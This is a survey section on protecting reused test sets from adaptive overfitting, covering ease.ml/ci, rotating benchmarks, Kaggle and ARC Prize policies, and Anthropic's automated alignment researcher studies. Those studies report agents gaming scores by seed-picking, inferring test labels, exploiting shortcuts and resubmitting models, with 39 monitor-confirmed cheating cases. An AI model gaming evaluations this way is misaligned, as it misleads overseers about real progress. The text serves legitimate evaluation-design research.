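The fully adaptive mode needs 156,956 labels to test whether each of 32 models exceeds a fixed accuracy, with a tolerance of 1 point and 99.99% confidence. It needs this many because the calculation covers all $2^{32}$ possible sequences of passes and failures. The non-adaptive and hybrid modes need 63,381 labels per set. Using a new set for each model would take about 2 million labels.

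On these numbers, the hybrid mode needs fewer labels if at most one of the 32 changes passes before the last test. With two passes, it needs three sets, or 190,000 labels. The fully adaptive figure is high because it allows for any number of passes. A cap on passes, as in the one-bit ladder, would shorten the list of histories and make reuse more attractive.

Comparing two models takes more labels than measuring one. With the same settings, the fully adaptive mode needs 641,684 labels by Renggli and colleagues' basic calculation. If the condition also requires that no more than 10% of predictions change, the difference between the scores varies less, and about 67,000 labels are enough.

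Renggli and colleagues also need fewer labels because they label only the examples on which the two models differ. If both models give the same answer, the true label can't affect the comparison. Finding the differences requires only a supply of unlabelled examples. They estimate that each change needs 2,188 labels, or three hours' work for one person at five seconds per label.

That figure is too optimistic for a long search, because its formula allows for only one test. For 32 fully adaptive tests, the same calculation gives nearly 6,800 labels per change, which is more than nine hours' work. But some of those examples will already have labels from earlier comparisons, so later changes should need fewer new labels.

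Labelling only the examples on which a candidate and the current system disagree narrows the gap between the policies. In the 200-test example, if each candidate disagrees with the current system on 10% of the examples, each separate set of 18,000 needs about 1,800 labels, which reduces the total from 3.6 million to 360,000. The saving is much smaller when many candidates share a set. With six sets, each would be used for about 33 tests, and the evaluator would label 97% of each set if the disagreements were random. Real candidates probably differ from the current system on many of the same difficult examples, which would leave more of each set unlabelled.

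The method works best with two classes. With more, the two models can disagree and both be wrong, so the evaluator pays for a label that shows no difference in their accuracy. It saves little when running the system is the main expense, as it is for an agent that spends an hour on each test task.

Renggli and colleagues tested ease.ml/ci on eight successive models from a competition to recognize emotions in text messages, with 5,509 test examples. By a standard calculation, detecting improvements within 2 points over seven comparisons would take 44,268 examples. Their version needed no more than the 5,509 available, although its fully adaptive mode required a slightly wider tolerance of 2.2 points. Under all three conditions they tried, the system finally selected the seventh model rather than the eighth, in agreement with the test results.

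They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 tests reasonable for many users, since two to four engineers can produce them in a day at two seconds per label. A team that submits one change a day would need one day of labelling a month. An AutoResearch agent that submitted every five-minute experiment would use up 32 tests in under three hours. Fresh test data is therefore practical for such an agent only if it does most of its work on development data.

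### The Everlasting Database

When several developers use the same test data, they have to agree on who pays to replace it. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) proposes a service that answers questions indefinitely and funds its own data by charging users for each query. Prices are measured in new examples, and queries that wear out the data cost much more than others.

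The service holds two sets of equal size, $S$ and $T$, and promises that every answer will be within a tolerance $\tau$ of the truth. For the $i$th query, it

1. computes the candidate's average score on each set;
2. if the two averages differ by at most $\tau/2$, returns the average on $S$ with a little random noise, and charges $96/(\tau^2 i)$ examples;
3. if they differ by more, stops using both sets and charges whoever sent the query for new ones, minus the money already in hand;
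4. buys two new sets, each three times as large as before, and answers the query from those.

As with Thresholdout, a wide gap between the two scores is a sign of overfitting. Here the overfitting is to $S$, because the answers come from $S$. The service also moves on to new data after a certain number of queries even if nothing has gone wrong, but by then the ordinary charges have paid for the new data.

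With a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the service starts with about 15,800 examples, half in each set, and can use them to answer up to 239 queries. The sender of the first query contributes 9,600 examples, the sender of the tenth 960, and the sender of the hundredth 96. The next pair of sets requires 47,300. The first nine queries bring in 27,200, so if the tenth overfits, its sender has to contribute the remaining 20,200 in addition to the usual 960.

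The service doesn't have to identify which users are adaptive, or even which user sent each query. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, with high probability, someone who sends $M$ queries without using any earlier answers pays only the ordinary charges, totaling at most order $\log M$. A user whose $M$ queries build on one another, but not on anyone else's answers, pays at most about $\sqrt M$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Agents that pool their answers count as one user. No pricing scheme could do much better than either rate.

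This pricing is fairer than a shared query budget, where one careless agent can exhaust the data for everybody. Adaptive users who don't overfit also pay only the ordinary price. But a single query can be very expensive, and the agent charged for it may have built on other agents' answers without causing most of the overfitting itself. Woodworth and colleagues describe a variant based on Thresholdout that limits the price of each query but has a higher total cost.

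The bounds that Woodworth and colleagues can prove require far too much data for practical use. A thousand non-adaptive queries could require up to 76,000 examples, compared with about 530 for an evaluator who has all the candidates in advance. For a thousand adaptive queries at the same tolerance, the theorem rules out the penalty only when each set has more than 50 million examples. Woodworth and colleagues expect better analysis to reduce the constants, and they report no experiments on how many examples typical users would have to supply.

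Like ease.ml/ci, the service can publish its retired sets as training data. Users who can't afford many queries would then benefit from data that others paid for.

### Benchmarks that change on a schedule

Several public benchmarks now replace their questions regularly. LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, according to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), so the whole set is replaced in roughly six months. The new questions come from recent competitions, papers and news articles. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, plans to publish its tasks in numbered waves of 300.

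These schedules are mainly meant to keep questions out of training data and to stay ahead of improving models. They are slow protection against an agent's own search, since an AutoResearch agent could run about 52,000 experiments in the six months that a LiveBench question stays in use. To limit adaptivity, an evaluator should replace examples based on how much the agent has learned from them, as ease.ml/ci does, rather than on a fixed schedule.

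Scores from different versions are hard to compare. *OS-Omni* deliberately makes each wave harder, with longer tasks and more applications, and reports results separately for each version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), another benchmark for computer use, allows comparisons only within one official release, because changes to the tasks, websites, code or operating-system image can all affect scores. To correct an error, its maintainers publish a new release and leave the old one unchanged.

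Even repairing a benchmark can change scores by more than most of an agent's improvements do. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which updates a benchmark of office tasks, the same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the 2024 version and 57% on the corrected one. The corrections affected about 14% of the tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, changes to the test environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. In a log that mixed scores from both versions, the gain from the repair would appear to come from whatever change the agent made at the time.

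Model rankings hold up better than scores on fresh test data. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which updates a benchmark for models that handle images and text, found that the overall order of the models stayed largely the same, although results for individual abilities agreed less closely. The order also held up on the new ImageNet test images. These results suggest that an old test set can still rank models that are far apart, but they provide little evidence about successive candidates in one agent's search, which may differ by half a point.

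For promotion decisions, the evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring both the candidate and the current system on the new set. A harder set then lowers both scores. Without this step, chance could mislead the evaluator even if the difficulty stayed the same. An 80%-accurate system's scores on two fresh sets of 18,000 examples from the same source differ by about 0.4 points through chance alone. Rescoring requires one extra run of the current system per set, which takes little compute for a classifier but a lot for an agent that needs hours per task.

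### Forecasts scored by later events

When the task is forecasting, new test data arrives as time passes. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) used such data to check what research agents had found. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of such forecasts is notoriously hard to beat.

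In Shin's adaptation of Karpathy's loop, Claude Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code, could edit one script, and a fixed program scored the script on 65 quarterly forecasts from the end of 2000 to the end of 2016. Each forecast could use only data from earlier quarters. Three independent runs produced 661 experiments, and the agents saw the exact score every time. Shin put together the data for 2017 to 2025, another 36 quarters, only after the searches had ended, and then scored the final scripts on them.

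The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, a measure of its typical forecast error, divided by that of the simple average. A value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the simple average.

| Method | Search sample, 2000–2016 | Holdout, 2017–2025 | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best averaging rule from an earlier study | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
| Agent run 1 (232 experiments) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
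| Agent run 2 (228 experiments) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Agent run 3 (201 experiments) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

On the search sample, all three agents beat the average by a wide margin. Run 2 cut the error almost in half, and run 3 scored better than run 1. On later data, run 2 was still 19% better than the average and run 1 was 5.5% better, but run 3 was 9% worse.

Shin also scored simpler versions of each method, and the results show how little could be learned about individual changes from the search scores. Most of Run 2's success came from correcting each forecast for the latest error, which cut its relative error from 0.869 to 0.510 on the search sample and from 0.990 to 0.811 on the holdout. Run 3's final method blended in a second model, and its relative error on the search sample was 0.808, compared with 0.870 for a simpler version. On the holdout, the final method did clearly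 worse than the simpler version, which scored 1.005.

Overfitting is only one possible reason for the losses. The holdout period includes the pandemic, and the simple average's error doubled. The earlier study's averaging rule lost most of its advantage too, although people had also chosen it on the search sample. When the test data come from a new period, the evaluator can't tell whether a method never worked or stopped working.

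The holdout is also small, with only 36 related quarters, so the statistical tests have little power and Shin treats them as descriptive. None of the agents' gains over the simple average was statistically significant. Run 2 had a one-sided p-value of 0.127, and if its advantage continued at the same rate, reaching the 5% level would take roughly 19 years of holdout data in total. When Shin rebuilt the earlier data from current sources, which changed past growth figures by 0.08 points on average, run 3 went from 9% worse than the simple average to 4% better. The results for the other two runs hardly changed.

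Pretraining could also have helped the agents, as in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. Shin kept the later data out of the agents' workspace, but Claude's training data may have covered how the economy developed after 2016. Only data from after Claude's training would rule that out.

### Delay and drift

At two seconds per example, one person needs ten hours to label a new test set of 18,000 examples, enough time for an agent to run 120 five-minute experiments. The evaluator can prepare the next set in advance or let the agent continue on development data during the labeling. Neither option helps when the labels depend on events that haven't happened yet.

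The choice depends on drift, a gradual change in the data, as well as on label counts. The guarantees for a reused test set assume that it comes from the same source as the data that matters. If that source changes, REUSE can keep certifying improvements for a population that no longer exists, however carefully the evaluator rations answers. Fresh data is then necessary even if the agent has never submitted anything. Terminal-Bench's maintainers had to revise 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, 12 of them because of what they call task drift.

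When the data source is changing and the evaluator replaces the test set often, each promoted change is an improvement on the data of its time, so the gains can't simply be added together. A change that helped in March could do harm in September, after the evaluator has retired the test set used to approve it. To catch this, the evaluator can keep some earlier versions of the system and compare them with the current one on each new set. Renggli and colleagues note that ease.ml/ci can't detect drift by itself, and suggest testing one fixed model on successive test sets.

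### Rare events and slow outcomes

For some tasks, a new test set costs more than any reasonable budget allows. Suppose a bank wants a program to catch more of a type of fraud that occurs once in 10,000 payments. To detect a 1-percentage-point rise in the share of frauds caught, at the disagreement rate used above, each fresh set needs about 18,000 frauds, which means collecting 180 million payments. The bank could invent artificial frauds instead, but the agent would then be improving at catching the artificial ones.

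When outcomes take years to observe, a developer can't get fresh test data quickly at any price. For example, no one can score a model's predictions of five-year survival on today's patients until five years from now. Older records are available immediately, but each hospital has a limited number, and they describe older treatments. A developer in this position has to keep the existing test set and limit what agents learn from it.

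Small suites of hand-written tests are a more ordinary case. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improves AI agents using suites so small that the held-out part usually has four to eight cases, each worth 12 to 25 percentage points. If a suite has fewer than 20 cases, the system holds none out. In the largest suite, one revision raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which the paper considers good evidence that the improvement was general. But 10.5 points is a gain of only two cases. Even if the other 17 results stayed the same, a useless revision that changed two results would improve both a quarter of the time.

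## How do competitions, benchmarks and AI labs limit access to their test sets?

Competitions, benchmarks and AI labs mostly protect their test data with simple rules, such as a daily limit on submissions and a second test set that stays hidden until the end. None of the examples below uses a Ladder mechanism, adds noise to scores or keeps a privacy budget. A hidden final set can provide a strong guarantee, but there is usually no guarantee for the scores that guide the search.

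### Kaggle's public and private scores

A Kaggle competition has a public and a private leaderboard, each based on a different part of the test set. Kaggle's *InClass Setup Guide* explains that the public part determines the live standings and the private part determines the final standings, which only the host can see until the competition ends. Participants usually download all the test inputs without knowing which part each one belongs to. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, an extract from a handbook for competitors, adds that some newer competitions also withhold most of the inputs and supply them only when a submission runs.

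On Kaggle, the host decides how many submissions a team can make each day and how many it can enter for the final ranking (Doerschuk-Tiberi, *Upskill your org in ML/AI with Kaggle*). A daily limit alone doesn't set a query budget, because the total also depends on how long the competition lasts. Five submissions a day add up to about 300 in two months and 1,825 in a year, the longest a competition can run. Zindi, another competition platform, also limits the total. In the forum question *Submission Limits*, jonanakai (2026) reported a cap of 5 a day and 100 overall, although the published rules still allowed 10 and 300. Zindi had changed the limits during the contest. Lowering a cap is safe, because a guarantee that holds for 300 submissions also holds for 100.

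Blum and Hardt say that Kaggle protects its public leaderboard mainly by limiting resubmissions, and to a lesser extent by reducing the precision of scores. For accuracy scores, rounding to five decimals hides nothing unless the public part of the test set has more than 100,000 examples. With 3,600 examples, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.00028, which still shows at five decimals. An error bound based on counting the possible sequences of 100 such scores gives a margin of about 34 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 100 submissions fixed in advance.

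Scores on the private part are much more reliable, because no team sees its private scores while it is still submitting. Suppose 200 teams each enter two finalists, and the host scores their accuracy on 8,400 private examples. With 95% confidence, all 400 scores are within 2.4 percentage points of the models' true accuracy, however much the teams have overfitted the public part. This guarantee covers only one use of the private part, because developers can adapt later models to the published private scores.

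Some contests score every submission on the private set. In one DrivenData contest, each team's best private score counts automatically, according to the organizers' forum reply, *Increase submissions limit*. With 1,830 submissions instead of 400, the margin of error rises only from 2.4 to 2.6 points, but teams that submit more have more chances to get a high score by luck. If a team submits 100 models that are all 80% accurate and make independent errors, the best will score about 1.1 points too high on average on 8,400 examples. If the team can enter only two finalists, the better one will score about 0.2 points too high on average. A team's models usually share many of their errors, which makes the real advantage smaller.

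Kaggle's introductory competitions never close. Their leaderboard drops submissions after two months so that newcomers compete against recent submissions, according to a copy of Kaggle's documentation on Hugging Face. The test set stays the same, however, and participants keep whatever they learned from their old scores.

### ImageNet and Baidu's 30 accounts

The test server for the ImageNet challenge allowed two submissions a week. In May 2015, ImageNet reported that one group had used several accounts to get around the limit (ImageNet, 2015). A second notice identified a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, which had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

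The organizers gave two reasons why the extra submissions mattered. The team could pick the best of many similar models by test score and use test results to decide which methods to develop further. They called the first advantage "small but potentially significant". On 100,000 images, the score of a 95%-accurate classifier has a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, so the best of 200 equally good classifiers with independent errors would score about 0.2 points too high. The effect of choosing methods by their test results is harder to estimate because it can build up over many submissions.

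The organizers asked Baidu not to submit for 12 months. The request covered every task in the challenge because the tasks shared parts of their data and new work could build on the disputed results. Ren Wu, who signed the team's apology for exceeding the limit, later lost his job at Baidu. He told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

A limit per account works only if the host can tell who is behind each account. The rules in DrivenData's *Problem description*, for example, ban multiple accounts and private code sharing between teams. Blum and Hardt suggest a leaderboard that doesn't rely on honest registration. It keeps one Ladder for each rank instead of one for each team, and compares every new submission with the ranks in turn. Opening more accounts then gives a participant no new Ladders to query.

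### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test how well AI systems solve unfamiliar puzzles and games. Its testing policy, published by ARC Prize, divides the tasks into three sets:

- The **public set** is open to everyone for research and development.
- The **semi-private set** is for testing commercial models. The tasks pass through the servers of the company that runs the model, so ARC Prize requires the company not to retain them.
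- The **private set** is available only to a few trusted parties and decides the results of ARC Prize's contests.

ARC Prize acknowledges that some semi-private tasks may leak over time. It turns off web search during tests because a search could send the tasks to outside websites, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

ARC Prize also chooses which models to test. A commercial service must earn more than $10 million a month to qualify, on the theory that a company with many customers needs a model that does well outside benchmarks. Each reported score comes from a single run costing at most $10,000. ARC Prize says in its policy that the tests are not "an iterative development tool", but it sets no maximum number of tests per company. A lab that tests a few models a year learns little from the scores, but the policy doesn't guarantee a numerical limit on how much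 it can learn.

ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores to detect overfitting. Since anyone can study the public tasks, systems tend to overfit them first, and a shrinking gap between the two scores may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. When ARC Prize agrees to verify an outside submission, it accepts the new score only if the two results are within 10 points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 or 15 for ARC-AGI-3. This check resembles the comparison in Thresholdout, but without noise or a budget.

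The 3-point tolerance is strict for a small benchmark. With 120 independent tasks in each set, a system that was 50% accurate on both would fail this check nearly two-thirds of the time by chance. ARC Prize closely matches the difficulty of the two ARC-AGI-2 sets, which should reduce differences due to chance.

ARC Prize's Kaggle contests use its semi-private and private sets much as other hosts use the public and private parts of a test set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on the private set and allows no internet access during evaluation, so a submitted program can't send the tasks elsewhere. According to an earlier version of ARC Prize's page, the live standings show semi-private scores, while private scores decide the winners. ARC Prize's general rules for 2026 require contestants to publish their code before they receive an official private score, so they can't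 revise an entry in response to that score.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest had 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. That is about ten entries per team, far fewer than a research agent could submit. But if the hidden set stays the same from year to year, a contestant who builds on last year's published winner also indirectly uses the semi-private scores its creators saw.

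### Anthropic's agents with unlimited submissions

Anthropic has described two studies in which Claude-based agents worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced one of them in April. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with labels from a weaker one. The experiment measured how much of the performance gap the agents' methods closed:

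$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a-w}{c-w},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the trained model, $w$ that of the weak teacher, and $c$ that of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher has an accuracy of 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a model with 75% has a PGR, or "performance gap recovered", of 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents that worked in parallel for five days. The researchers removed all training and test labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents sent predictions to a remote service and received a PGR score for each submission. They pooled their answers by sharing findings in a forum and uploading copies of their code.

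There was no limit on submissions. Wen and colleagues found that a cap stopped the agents from exploiting the scoring system only when it was very low, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under a more practical cap, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still exploited the system in the same ways. They report no test of coarser scores, which might have worked better.

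The agents used several of these tricks. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score, and used it to train the next one. Others inferred a few test labels from small differences between scores, a weakness Zheng had pointed out in leaderboards with exact ranks. In the case the paper describes, the agents recovered five labels, which on a test set of 5,000 examples could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points, or PGR by 0.005 if the performance gap was 20 points. That would explain little of a high score.

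The best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat data. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached 0.23. The 0.97 was measured on the test data that the agents had been querying, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited access had essentially turned this test set into a validation set.

To see whether the results held up, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding data, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. In a trial with Anthropic's production system, another successful method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The success on chat data therefore partly carried over, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the data and models.

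Limiting access to scores wouldn't have prevented a shortcut that one agent found on the mathematics data. The most common answer to a question was usually correct, so the agent could do well without the weak teacher. The shortcut also worked on new test examples, so it really did improve population performance, but it didn't show that the agent had solved the intended problem.

### Search scores, a held-out benchmark and an audit

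The later study kept more of its data away from the agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave teams of five agents ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). Each team had up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The study therefore mainly limited time and computing power, not the number of submissions.

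A separate evaluator tested each trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents saw each of these shares and their geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. With shares of 80%, 80% and 10%, the geometric mean is 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. The evaluator also reported whether the model had passed a check for loss of general ability.

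Agents can overfit a benchmark without seeing its test examples, because the coin-tossing attack needs only scores. The paper by Chen and colleagues therefore goes too far when it claims that its agents couldn't overfit because they submitted models and never saw the test examples. If a team had received 150 exact accuracy scores on 5,000 examples, a bound based on counting the possible sequences of scores could guarantee only that test accuracy was within about 36 points of true accuracy. The paper does acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is.

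They also had two checks that the agents never saw. One was a held-out benchmark for each problem, which the operating system blocked the agents from accessing. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten problems. If the methods had made no difference, this would happen in about one in a thousand experiments. The result is good evidence that the searches made progress overall, but it doesn't show whether their last few improvements were real.

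The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed different data for the final test, which they ran with Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. The chosen methods reduced the unwanted behaviour for almost every problem and conversation length. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

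In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri scores as feedback. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Choosing the best attempt probably inflated the 65% somewhat, and because Petri guided the search, it wasn't the independent check it was in the main experiment.

The five agents shared their code and results through a forum. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the forum's benefit is uncertain.

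A monitor reviewed all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. This can work when the scoring is random, as it is when a language model judges free-form answers. An evaluator can prevent it by returning the stored score when an agent resubmits a model.

### Information outside the counted answers

All the guarantees for reused test sets assume that the agent learns about the holdout set only through the answers the evaluator counts. Suppose the agent also finds a file containing $b$ bits of information about the holdout set. For each transcript, there are now up to $2^b$ possible final candidates, so the margin becomes

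$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)+b\ln2}{2n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of possible transcripts and $\delta$ the failure probability allowed for this candidate. With 5,000 examples, the one-bit ladder's margin at the seventh improvement was 4.7 points. If 100 yes/no labels leak, it rises to 9.6 points, and with 1,000 labels it reaches 27.

The calculation works only if somebody knows how much information leaked. A developer may be able to count the labels left in a workspace. But if test examples were in the agent's pretraining data, the developer usually can't tell how much the agent remembers, and so can't calculate a revised margin.

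Rounding scores or limiting the number of submissions makes no difference when an agent reports its own score, because its program can report any value. AIRA2 replaced self-reported scores with external scoring.

Leaks are also hard to predict. Wen and colleagues write that none of them had foreseen the tricks their agents used, and that the agents found new ones after the researchers changed the environment. They recommend testing the final methods on entirely separate data sets.

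Ordinary precautions cover the most obvious routes:

- **A separate scoring service** keeps the labels and scoring code outside the agent's workspace, and returns only the agreed answer.
- **A query log** outside the workspace records every submission and answer, including failures. The evaluator needs it to count queries and to spot duplicates or linked accounts.
- **An untouched final set** provides a score that the search could not have influenced, as long as nobody uses the set for earlier decisions.

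Chen and colleagues require a monitor to approve the exact code of each method before training, and the evaluator doesn't score code that has changed since approval. The agent also has to write a description of the method before it sees the result, and it can't edit that description later. These rules make cheating easier to detect, but they don't limit what an honest agent learns from its scores.

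The table summarizes the main practices. "Fixed in advance" means that, if the data stayed secret, we can use the ordinary margin for candidates chosen without answers from that set.

| Practice | What it returns | How often | Who learns it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, public part | Score, to five decimals in Blum and Hardt's account | Daily limit set by the host | Everyone, through the leaderboard | None that is useful after many adaptive submissions |
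| Kaggle, private part | Final score | After the competition | Everyone | Fixed in advance |
| ImageNet server in 2015 | Test score | Twice a week | Submitting team | None stated, and extra accounts evaded the limit |
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | Score | One run per reported score for commercial models, live scores in contests | The public | None stated, with some risk of leakage |
| ARC Prize, private set | Final contest score | After the contestant publishes the code | The public | Fixed in advance on first use |
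| Wen and colleagues, chat test data | PGR | Unlimited | Nine agents sharing results | None, but the researchers tested two methods on other data |
| Chen and colleagues, search benchmarks | Overall and separate scores, plus an ability check | As often as time and computing power allow | Five agents sharing results | None |
| Chen and colleagues, held-out benchmark | Score | After the search | Researchers | Fixed in advance, with a correction for comparing several leading methods |
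| Chen and colleagues, Petri in the main experiment | Audit score | After the researchers choose a method | Researchers | Fixed in advance |
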